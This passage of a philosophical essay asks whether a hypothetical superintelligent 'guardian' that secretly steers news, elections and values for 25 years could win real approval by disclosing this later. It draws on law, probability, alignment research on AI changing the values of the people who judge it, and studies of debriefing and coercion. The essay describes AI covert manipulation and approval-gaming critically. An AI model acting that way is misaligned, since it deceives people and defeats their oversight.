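Secrecy also prevents opposition from developing. If the guardian had ruled openly, critics would have spent 25 years attacking it in books, songs and lectures, and even its supporters would have heard the case against it. Because it ruled in secret, its critics have to start in year 25, when it has already had 25 years to prepare.

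Williams thought people have a particular interest in not being in someone's power without recognising it. On that view, the secrecy is wrong in itself, not only because of its effect on the vote.

### Ending the influence before asking

The law has long dealt with approval from people under someone's influence. If a patient gives his house to his doctor, or a follower hands her savings to her spiritual adviser, English courts may presume undue influence and require the recipient to show that the gift was freely made. The giver can confirm the gift later, but under *Moxon v Payne* (1873) only if he knows all the facts, knows that he is entitled to undo the transaction, and is completely free of the influence.

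*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows how this works when the influence is well meant. A young woman joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it most of her property. Its rules forbade the sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The superior had kept nothing for herself and spent the money on charity, but the Court of Appeal held that the woman could originally have recovered her gifts. She lost because she had left in 1879 and didn't sue until 1885. Her silence after leaving counted against her because she was then free to take advice, whereas silence while she was still a member would have proved very little.

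By this standard, the guardian would have to disclose everything, give up its power and allow people time to adjust before holding the vote. During that time it couldn't influence the news, even to correct a false story about itself, or intervene to stop a pandemic. If it kept a reserve power for emergencies, people would still be voting under its protection, and some would vote to keep that protection.

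It is also hard to tell when such influence has ended. In *Lancashire Loans v Black* (1934), the court found that a daughter had signed loan papers under her mother's influence even though she had married and left home. A guardian's influence would likewise persist through editors who kept their posts and textbooks that nobody had rewritten. Waiting longer would let more of this influence fade, but more of the people who were adults in year one would die in the meantime.

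### Judges the guardian never touched

Another possible solution is to leave the judgment to people the guardian never influenced. Newey quotes Williams as allowing that the people who must be satisfied may include outside groups and influential critics as well as a state's own subjects. This is fairly easy to arrange for an ordinary state, because foreigners can send observers.

If a guardian steers the whole world, no foreign public is outside its influence and able to judge it independently. A few isolated peoples might have escaped its attention, but they would need years of schooling to understand the record, and whoever chose their teachers could shape their judgment. Another possible source is opinion recorded before the guardian's rule began. Old constitutions, surveys and court judgments show what people thought about secret power without the guardian's influence, but they were written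 by people who never imagined this situation, so they don't address the questions it raises.

The guardian could plan for this by leaving one country alone from the start, so that its people could later judge the guardian's rule. It would have to stay out of that country's news, elections and markets for 25 years, and let its people suffer disasters that it prevented elsewhere. Even then, they would trade with the rest of the world and watch its films, so the guardian would still have some indirect influence on them. Using people this way would be ugly, and they would have a grievance against the guardian for letting them suffer.

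Judges whom the guardian hadn't influenced could at best give a more reliable opinion of its rule. They couldn't forgive the guardian on behalf of the people it ruled or ratify what it did to them, just as a neighbour can't confirm a gift that someone else made to a spiritual adviser. Only the people it ruled have the standing to approve, and the guardian may have spoiled their judgment.

### A long free debate

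Even if no one is free of the influence, people might still overcome it by arguing with one another. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that a justification is sound if people would accept it in a discussion free of improper power. In year 25, such a discussion would require opening the archive to everyone and letting people argue for as long as they needed.

Williams objected that persuasion is a form of power, and that nobody can say in advance, for all discussions, which power is improper. Newey similarly argues that politics has to settle what the ideal conditions are before anyone can apply them. The people who would settle this in year 25 grew up under the guardian. Still, a debate that starts out unfair can become fairer. Europeans in 1700 had learned nearly everything they knew about kings from people who served kings, yet by 1800 many Europeans had stopped believing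 in the divine right to rule.

That change took several generations of quarrelling, with rival churches, foreign presses and mutually hostile governments. The guardian's public would need debate that was just as hard to control. The guardian might have to give its critics the archive before anyone else, and fund their research without choosing who got the money. A superintelligence could probably win any argument, whether or not it was right, but if it said nothing, people would lose the only witness who knew why it acted. It could perhaps answer written questions about facts and leave the advocacy to humans.

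It would also have to accept that the debate might never settle. If opinion did settle after two or three generations, hardly anyone alive would have lived under the guardian, and people would judge it much as we judge Napoleon.

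## How much a shaped verdict can show

Courts will usually hear a witness who owes the defendant money, but give her testimony less weight. People in year 25 could likewise treat a shaped public's approval as testimony from a witness with a reason to be biased. How much weight it would still have can be roughly estimated with basic probability theory.

### Approval as evidence

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. Suppose we start with even odds that the guardian ruled well, and that a public it hadn't influenced would approve of good rule 90 percent of the time. That public would also approve of bad rule 20 percent of the time, because people sometimes mistake good luck for good government.

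Suppose that 100 of 200 guardians ruled well, and that free publics would approve of 90 of those and 20 of the rest. Then 90 of the 110 approved guardians ruled well, so learning that a guardian won approval raises the probability that it ruled well from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

The guardian's influence weakens this evidence. Let *q* be the share of cases in which that influence guarantees public approval, whatever the record contains. At *q* = 0.8, 80 of the 100 good guardians win automatically and 18 of the other 20 win on merit, for a total of 98. Among the 100 bad guardians, 80 win automatically and 4 of the other 20 win by luck, for a total of 84. Approval now raises the probability that the guardian is good only to 98/182, or about 54 percent. At *q* = 1, every guardian wins, so approval is no evidence that the guardian is good.

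| Share of verdicts fixed (*q*) | Approval if rule was good | Approval if rule was bad | Chance of good rule after approval | Chance of good rule after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 36% | 72% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 84% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | never happens |

Even a small amount of influence over verdicts makes approval much weaker evidence. If a guardian fixed only one verdict in five, approval would lose nearly a third of its value as evidence.

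The guardian's influence doesn't weaken disapproval as evidence, however. That influence only produces approval, so a public that disapproves must have judged freely. Similarly, an employer learns almost nothing from a mother's praise of her son, but should probably listen if she advises against hiring him. Free publics disapprove of 10 percent of good guardians and 80 percent of bad ones, a ratio of 8 to 1 against the guardian. At *q* = 0.8, those figures fall to 2 percent and 16 percent, and the ratio is still 8 to 1.

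Disapproval becomes rare when a guardian shapes the verdict. If a free public would condemn a bad guardian 80 percent of the time, a bad guardian that fixes 80 percent of verdicts in its own favor faces disapproval only 16 percent of the time.

### If bad guardians shape more

The example so far assumes that good and bad guardians shape their publics equally, but a bad guardian has more to hide and would probably try harder. Suppose bad guardians fix 95 percent of verdicts and good ones only 30 percent. Then 93 of the 100 good guardians win approval (30 automatically and 63 on merit), and so do 96 of the 100 bad ones. Approval now slightly lowers the probability of good rule, to 93/189, or about 49 percent.

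The effect of disapproval also reverses. Only 7 good guardians and 4 bad ones would face it, so it raises the probability of good rule to about 64 percent. If a public can still condemn its ruler, the ruler probably has not shaped the public's views. Most people already reason like this about dictators. When one announces that he has won 99 percent of the vote, they suspect that the count was rigged.

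Approval counts as evidence against the guardians only if bad guardians shape people's verdicts far more than good ones do. Even if good guardians never shaped anyone, bad ones would have to fix more than 87.5 percent of verdicts in advance. A human government could rarely manage that, but a superintelligence with 25 years to work on it might.

On these numbers, people would learn more from finding out whether the verdict was free than from the verdict itself. Good guardians leave 70 verdicts in 100 free, and bad ones leave 5. If an inquiry established that this public had judged freely, the probability of good rule would rise to 93 percent (70/75), and learning that the public approved would raise it to 98 percent. Investigators with limited time should therefore examine what the guardian did to the news before they look at opinion polls.

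### Millions of voters who share a source

The calculation treats the public as a single witness, but a real vote has millions of voters. If they judged independently, their combined verdict would be very strong evidence even if each voter were only slightly reliable. But the guardian's voters have spent years reading stories from the same hidden editor, so their judgments aren't independent.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how people who share a source can go wrong even if nobody means to mislead them. Each person estimates an unknown quantity using her own measurements, which are noisy but right on average, and the advice of an AI that forms its view by collecting everyone's views. When the AI reports back, each person partly hears her own opinion again, mistakes it for independent evidence and becomes surer of it. The AI then collects these surer opinions,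 and the loop continues.

Whether the loop leads the group to a false belief depends on how much the people and the adviser trust each other. Let *N* be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the group's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group settles on a false belief, even though everyone keeps taking honest measurements forever. With 100 people and one adviser, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1.

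People in the model never talk to each other, and real people also tend to trust a source less when it summarises a huge crowd. There is some evidence of a loop outside the model. Qiu and colleagues examined real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out, though in some cases variety increased.

A guardian could start such a loop without promoting any opinion of its own. It reads people's opinions and chooses stories that suit them, and people take the stories as news about the world. By year 25, an 80 percent majority might largely reflect a few early opinions that had been fed back to people many times.

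### What the calculation can't measure

A verdict also depends on the options people have. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* describes "agenda control", in which AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers. If people ratified the guardian's rule only to avoid chaos, their approval would be little evidence of how well it had ruled, even if nobody had altered their judgment.

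The calculation measures what we can learn from approval about the guardian's record. Its largest omission is whether approval gives the guardian any permission.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that treating a well-aligned system as automatically legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization". *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that distributes resources without discrimination but pursues a goal that the affected community never had a say in. This complaint would still hold even if it were certain that the guardian ruled well.

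### When the ruler changes what people value

The calculation also holds only if "ruled well" means the same thing in year 25 as in year one. But a guardian that changes people's values changes the standard they judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases.

Engineers often describe a machine that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process, in which a single fixed reward function scores every step. In the version that Carroll and colleagues proposed, the person's way of scoring can change, and the machine can change it. The model has these parts:

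- *s* is the situation in the outside world, one of a set *S* of possible situations.
- θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges. Θ is the set of all the states she could reach.
- *a* is the machine's action at a given step, from a set *A* of possible actions.
- *T* is the transition function. It gives the probability of each new *s* and θ, given the present ones and the machine's action.
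- *R*_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ, meaning the points she would give to any step.
- ξ (xi) is the whole history of situations, cognitive states and actions over *H* steps.
- *U*(ξ) is the overall score of that history.

The model doesn't supply *U*. Someone has to decide which of the person's successive selves should score each step.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores a step at −100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and +10 if it does nothing. Influenced Bob scores the same choices at +100 and −100. The totals over three steps therefore depend on which Bob scores them.

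| Whose values score the steps | AI influences Bob every time | AI does nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial values | −300 | +30 | Do nothing |
| The values he would have had without the AI | −300 | +30 | Do nothing |
| His values at each moment (real-time) | +100 | +30 | Influence |
| His final values | +300 | +30 | Influence |

Retrospective approval corresponds to the last row. Carroll and colleagues call it "carte blanche" for influence, because the AI can raise its score by changing the judge. This is a problem even though there is a good reason to ask for judgments in hindsight, which is that people often understand an event better when they look back on it. Changing the judge also rescores the first step, which Bob hated when it happened. An AI that planned only one step ahead would still take that step, for +100 instead of +10.

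The paper compares this with a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding its mistakes. The guardian has the same incentive on a much larger scale if it knows that only people's opinion in year 25 will count.

### Judging by other selves

Real-time scoring looks fairer, because the Bob who lives through each moment is the one who scores it. He gives −100 to the first step and +100 to each later one. Over two steps, the AI would do better to leave him alone, by 20 points to zero. From three steps on, influencing him scores higher, and over 100 steps it scores 9,800 against 1,000. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a machine that plans far enough ahead will change someone if doing so leads to a higher average score in the long run. For a guardian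 with a 25-year plan, the objections of people in year one would count as a small initial loss.

Real-time scoring also assumes that one Bob's points count as much as another's. Natural Bob could protect himself by claiming that the theories took 10,000 points from him, but influenced Bob could then raise his own figure, and neither would have a reason to stop. Weighing the anger of year one against the gratitude of year 25 would raise the same problem.

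An AI that followed Bob's initial values would protect him in the table's example. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same AI would keep feeding him theories and pull him back if he drifted away from them. A guardian that had taken over in 1900 and followed the values of that year would have had reason to withhold the vote from women. Following initial values can even lead to influence that the person comes to hate. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition helps him become a poet, and he then can't bear being one.

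The best values for judging a guardian seem to be those people would have had without it, because they allow for ordinary moral change but exclude whatever the guardian added. Bob wouldn't have changed by himself, so for him this standard gives the same result as his initial values. But voters who owe their existence to the guardian would have had no values without it. The standard would also give the guardian no credit for real improvements to people's values. People hire a good teacher because she changes her pupils more than they would have changed alone.

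### Requiring every self to agree

A more cautious rule is to act only when every possible self would accept the result. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as highly as doing nothing under every cognitive state in Θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it couldn't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Together, these two requirements are called ParetoUD.

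A manipulative policy that a person endorses afterward can pass only if their earlier self also agrees to it. For Bob, the criterion rules out constant influence because natural Bob prefers +30 to −300. Doing nothing always passes, since it can't be worse than itself. In Bob's case it is the only policy that passes, even though influenced Bob would score it −300.

The rule becomes stricter as the machine becomes more persuasive, because Θ contains every state that the person could reach, including ones she never will. A superintelligence that could talk people into almost any set of values would need the agreement of their possible selves under almost any set of values. Among billions of people and all their possible selves, at least one would surely prefer the election of year three as it would have been without interference, and one might even object to preventing the pandemic. The guardian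 would then be unable to act at all, and people would die because a self who never existed would have objected.

The paper accepts that the rule may allow only inaction. It suggests that designers might reconsider whether to build a machine that has no unambiguously good options. This advice is sensible for a recommendation system but less helpful once the pandemic has started.

Another example from the same paper makes it look unlikely that a better formula for *U* can be found. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energised Diana is glad of them and would want them even the next time she was tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Yet many people feel that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the AI should leave Bob alone, and no formula that uses only the scores can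 recommend both.

The guardian will say that its public is like Diana, and its critics will say that the public is like Bob. The final approval looks the same either way, so to settle the question people have to look at how the change came about, as Williams's critical theory principle requires.

### Limits on influence

Researchers since 2024 have mostly tried to add the missing information. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which draws on people's judgments about who should receive a kidney, separates legitimate changes of mind from those an AI might reasonably ignore. If someone revises her view after thinking over all the information, her later view should count for more. This would help Diana if she thinks it over, but a public can deliberate carefully about information that somebody else selected.

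Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial by rewarding inaction. They keep approval by the person's final self, but only as one of several limits on what an AI may do. The AI must also avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, and it mustn't increase factual errors in the beliefs her preferences depend on. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

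Their limit on influence is the most useful here. It compares the person's expected values under the AI with her expected values under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap at each step must stay below a maximum, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget. Final Bob's enthusiasm would no longer be enough, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist would exceed a reasonable budget.

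A hidden guardian would probably break the rule about factual errors early on, since people would wrongly believe they had chosen their own governments. The other limits depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, including the size of the budget and the baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The guardian itself would choose the budget and the baseline, as it chose its disclosure date.

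### Agreement that hides a shared mistake

A guardian might reply that it never pushed people towards new values and only helped them live by the ones they had. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models why this could still be a problem. In the model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of their values, which always lags slightly behind. Experience pulls people towards values that suit their changing circumstances, but their reliance on the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate.

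The strength of the pull matters a great deal. Suppose a person has no neighbours to influence her and her circumstances change at a steady speed. In the model, if her assistant pulls on her values at the same rate as it updates its estimate of them, she ends up twice as far behind her circumstances as she would be without the assistant. If it pulls at three times that rate, she ends up four times as far behind.

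She may not notice, because in this model people use the assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either of them is right. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap", in which the person's and the assistant's views stay close to each other but match the world less and less. The guardian's public might approve for the same reason. The public's approval would then be good evidence that it agreed with its ruler, but not that their views still matched the world.

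*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a more sinister version, "preference laundering", in which a system's own aims gradually become its users' preferences. The system can then claim it is only giving people what they want.

There is also some evidence that people give higher ratings to an AI that may be misleading them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, or make value judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this sort got more approval than average.

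Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted or made value judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret. Rating a single conversation is also very different from judging 25 years of rule. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, since people who don't realise that someone has misled them have no reason to lower their ratings.

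Until disclosure, everyone under the guardian is in that position. We would learn more from how much their view of recent years changed after disclosure than from how content they were before it.

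## What people say once they are told

Nobody has governed a country in secret for decades and then polled its people about it, but three kinds of cases each share a feature or two with the guardian's plan. Psychologists have deceived volunteers and then told them the truth, doctors have asked patients what they think of having been locked up, and governments have imposed unpopular rules and then measured opinion.

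All of these studies are much milder than the guardian's rule. The influence was usually slight, and the truth came out within minutes or months. Participants also had newspapers, friends and courts that the experimenter didn't control. For this reason, influence that survives disclosure in these studies is more informative than influence that disappears. If an hour's deception still affects people after an honest explanation, 25 years of it probably would too. But a debriefing that works in a laboratory might fail completely on a whole society.

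### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two classic experiments on debriefing, one with 60 high school students and one with 144 undergraduates, all of them female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students that they were good at this and others that they were bad at it, then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random.

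The students understood and accepted the explanation. Yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected better scores in future, than those who had been told they did badly. In the second experiment, other students who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also kept their false impressions.

This is probably because people look for explanations of what they have just learned. A student told that she scored well at judging suicide notes may recall that her friends often confide in her. That memory is still true after she learns the score was fake, so it continues to support her belief. Ross and colleagues therefore tried a "process" debriefing, in which the experimenter also explained how false impressions persist. This generally removed the students' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

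A guardian that published only a list of its interventions would be making the first, weaker kind of disclosure. It would do better to explain how the stories it promoted kept affecting what people noticed and believed. For example, someone who read for years about failing parliaments will have noticed each new failure and overlooked the successes, and she needs to know that her memories of those failures are not independent evidence that parliaments fail. But she has 25 years of such memories, while the students had about an hour's worth. The process debriefing also corrected the students' beliefs about themselves, which may be easier to correct than beliefs about politics.

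A full correction is also harder to define in her case. The students' scores were random, so any lasting effect was a mistake, but some of what she read about parliaments may have been true.

Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. In a dissertation by Miketta, volunteers played a virtual ball-tossing game in which simulated players left some of them out. The excluded volunteers felt worse, and a debriefing method reputed to be the most effective available did not change this. The effects lasted for several hours after the session. People who spent years ashamed of a failed business might likewise still feel ashamed after learning that the guardian had made it fail.

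### Writing with a biased assistant

More recent experiments come closer to what the guardian does to voters, because they involve political opinions and an AI that people don't suspect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to 500 independent judges, their posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Their answers to a survey afterwards did too.

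Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, then tested whether telling people about the bias helps. Dolan (2026) described their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's side afterwards than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

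Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. The arguments alone therefore can't explain the whole shift. Perhaps people who write a one-sided essay conclude that they must believe it, or adjust their opinion to match what they wrote. The researchers could not tell which. Either explanation would be bad news for the guardian's public, who would themselves have voted, argued and chosen careers on the basis of its stories.

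The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured each person's opinion weeks beforehand to see whose changed. They warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others just after. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion; "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

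This looks worse than the 1975 result, but the two debriefings differed. Williams-Ceci's team alerted people to the bias. Ross and colleagues got their best result by also explaining how a false impression survives its correction, so a fuller explanation might have worked for Williams-Ceci's team too. Some participants may also have thought about the arguments and found them convincing, in which case learning of the bias gave them only a weak reason to change their minds again. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the shift would have faded within a week or grown with repeated use.

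Most participants who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking. We would therefore learn very little from asking people in year 25 whether the guardian had influenced them, even if everyone answered honestly. Investigators would need a record of what people thought earlier, as Williams-Ceci's team had.

A shift of half a point on a five-point scale could matter in a close election. Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the result of an election. A guardian that steers elections needs only small shifts in the right places, and people have particular trouble noticing small shifts.

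People sometimes find out without any debriefing. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found users who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then wrote back to Claude with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Many had just damaged a relationship, so they had evidence that something was wrong. Most users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, expressed no regret in the conversation, although some lost money or friends by acting on it. Users rated the conversations at the time. Nobody told them months later what the researchers had found and asked them to rate the same conversations again, which would have been the closest test of the guardian's plan.

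### Milgram's grateful volunteers

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience come close to delayed disclosure. At Yale in 1961 and 1962, Milgram told volunteers that he was studying whether punishment helps people learn. Each volunteer asked a "learner" in the next room memory questions and gave him a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him scream and then go silent. In the best-known version, 65 percent continued to 450 volts.

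Russell (2024) explains in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* that roughly the first 600 volunteers left thinking that the shocks were real. For many years, psychologists had believed that Milgram told everyone the truth straight afterwards. One man checked the newspaper's death notices to see whether he had helped to kill the learner. The staff typically told volunteers that the machine's alarming labels were meant for small animals, so the learner had suffered less than he seemed to. Milgram feared that if they knew more, word would spread around New Haven and ruin the later sessions.

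Like the guardian, Milgram kept a secret because disclosure would have ended the project, and he revealed it when the project was over. He mailed the volunteers a report explaining the deception and why he thought it necessary, along with a questionnaire asking what they thought of the experiment.

In a survey of volunteers from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 84 percent were glad to have taken part and only 1.3 percent expressed real regret, according to the Open University. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 44 percent were "very glad" and that 64 percent said the experience had not bothered them at all since. About 659 of 800 volunteers replied, according to The Independent. Even if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy, some 69 percent of all the volunteers would still have been glad. When the psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked the experiments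 as unethical in 1964, Milgram cited this survey in his defence.

The survey shows that people can learn of a serious deception without resenting it. It is much weaker evidence that the deception was acceptable, mainly because the volunteers received the explanation and the questionnaire together. For *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), the psychologist Alex Haslam and colleagues studied the replies in Yale's archive and concluded that the volunteers were happy because Milgram had convinced them that they were contributing to a worthwhile scientific enterprise. One volunteer had disliked giving the shocks but had "complete confidence in the instructor". Stephen Reicher, another of the researchers, told The American Scholar that volunteers had been confused and even troubled until Milgram persuaded them that the cause was noble, and were then content.

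Interviews recorded just after the sessions differ from the mailed replies, as Jarrett (2017) reported in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to the interviews of 91 volunteers, 46 of whom had continued to 450 volts. Of those 46, 72 percent said at least once that they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 used the words "science" or "scientific". The enthusiasm for science in the mailed replies seems to have come largely from Milgram's report.

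The comparison isn't exact, since the interviewer asked people why they had continued and the questionnaire asked how they felt about having taken part. People can also come to value an experience for reasons they didn't have at the time. But the guardian, like Milgram, would have created the secret and would give the first full account of it, and it would be a far better writer than he was.

Milgram told the volunteers that their reactions were normal and understandable. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013), a review of the journalist Gina Perry's work in the archive, reports that in private notes he called the obedient ones "moral imbeciles" who could have staffed death camps. Some of the volunteers who wrote that they were delighted to have helped might have answered differently if they had known this.

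Perry also traced a few of the volunteers decades later. Herbert Winer, who taught at Yale, had been "boiling with anger" for days after his session. He came to admire Milgram once he knew the real purpose, but never forgave Milgram for putting him through it. Winer might still have truthfully answered on a questionnaire that he was glad to have taken part. Brannigan cautions that Perry's interviews are anecdotal, because she could not contact the volunteers systematically after 50 years. The project invited 120 volunteers to follow-up meetings with a psychiatrist, but only 32 attended. The interviews can't show how common lasting distress was, but they show that the survey missed some of it.

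### The "thank you" theory in psychiatry

Milgram's volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, whereas doctors commit some people to psychiatric hospitals against their will. The usual defence is that these patients will be thankful later, which the American psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory in 1975. The guardian has the same hope on a larger scale. Researchers have tested Stone's theory many times.

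*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, the largest study here, followed involuntary patients in ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 of them three months after admission, when about one in nine was still in hospital. Of these, 62.6 percent thought their admission had been right and 37.4 percent thought it had been wrong.

The interviewers reached only two-thirds of the patients in the study. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 42 percent, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 75 percent, if everyone they missed approved. Patients still angry with the hospital may well avoid its researchers, so the true rate is probably below the 62.6 percent found among those interviewed.

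Results from other studies vary even more. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33 and 81 percent of patients later saw their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, the figure was 68 percent among patients admitted by order of a prefecture's governor, but that was only 19 people. These studies asked different questions at different times, which explains some of the variation. Still, anyone who locks up a patient because they expect her to be grateful later runs a considerable risk of being wrong.

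People can also decide that their admission was necessary without being thankful for it. In the MacArthur Coercion Study, an American project of the 1990s, about half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital treatment later decided that they had needed it, but those who had felt coerced did not generally become grateful. *Coercion in psychiatric care* also describes a Swedish study in which 51 percent of committed patients said that they had been violated as a person during their care. So did 38 percent of voluntary patients, which suggests that some of the harm comes from how hospitals treat patients after admission.

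*Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* summarises interview research in which some patients described their admission as a "necessary emergency brake", others as an "unnecessary overreaction", and others as a "practice in need of improvement". People who took that last view of the guardian might accept that somebody had to stop the nuclear war but still object to how the guardian did it.

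In the European study, 57.7 percent of patients given medication against their will approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of the rest, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, diagnosis and other factors. Patients may particularly resent treatment that acts on their minds, but those who were forcibly medicated may also have been more ill or more opposed to treatment from the start. The researchers found no clear link between approval and physical restraint or seclusion, although their estimate for seclusion was too imprecise to rule one out.

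Thanks from psychiatric patients ought to be more credible than thanks from the guardian's public. A patient in a psychotic state may have lost much of her ability to judge her situation, and successful treatment restores it, whereas the adults of year one had no such impairment. Patients also know that they are in hospital, can usually appeal to a court or tribunal, and have relatives who remember how they behaved before. Even so, more than a third of the patients interviewed did not approve.

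The "thank you" theory can also become impossible to refute. If a patient is grateful, her doctors can say the treatment worked, and if she isn't, they can say she still lacks insight into her illness. A guardian facing an angry public could likewise decide that people were not yet ready to judge and postpone the vote. To prevent this, someone other than the guardian would have to decide in advance what would count as failure.

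### Approval of whatever is already in place

Patients' opinions may change because they feel better, but opinions can also change simply because something has become a fact. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin tested this with three field studies that compared people's attitudes just before and just after an expected change took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it was in force. After Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, smokers remembered having smoked in those places less than smokers surveyed earlier had reported. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than just before it.

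People had known for weeks or months that these changes were coming, and had hardly any time to see how well the changes worked. The most likely explanation is rationalisation, which here means finding reasons to like what one has to live with. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, that we start "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better". The effect is an average increase in support, so opponents don't necessarily become supporters overnight.

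In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit, was certain to come into force, and others that it might not. The first group tended to find reasons to support the restriction, while the second tended to oppose it and to value the restricted freedom more. A guardian that stayed in power after the revelation and could not be removed might therefore get more approval than one that people could still remove. Its past acts would be certain in either case, since events such as the year-three election could not be rerun.

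Approval can grow after a change because people discover that it works, rather than because they rationalise it. Stockholm is a useful case for distinguishing the two. In January 2006 the city began charging drivers to cross into or out of its centre, in a seven-month trial. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand. Traffic across the boundary then fell by about a fifth, and drivers could see that the streets were emptier. In a referendum that September, about 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It became permanent in August 2007, and within a few years support had risen to around 70 percent.

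The timing helps to separate the two explanations. The trial ended on July 31, and most of the traffic came back. When people voted seven weeks later, there was no charge in place for them to make peace with, and they had seen the city both with it and without it. If they had only been rationalising, their support should have fallen when the charge was suspended. So the majority in September was probably due in large part to learning. (The city was voting for itself. In most of the surrounding municipalities that held votes of their own, where many people drove in to work, majorities opposed the charge.)

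The later rise to 70 percent is harder to explain by learning alone, because voters already knew what the charge did to traffic. Familiarity and rationalisation probably helped. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the scheme, has said that more than half of the people who changed their minds believed they had supported it all along. Like the Ontario smokers, they misremembered their earlier views.

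The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applied Laurin's findings to New York's plan for a similar charge, and predicted that drivers would view it slightly more favourably whatever it did to their commutes. It also noted that the size of the shift in opinion varies. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes changed less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

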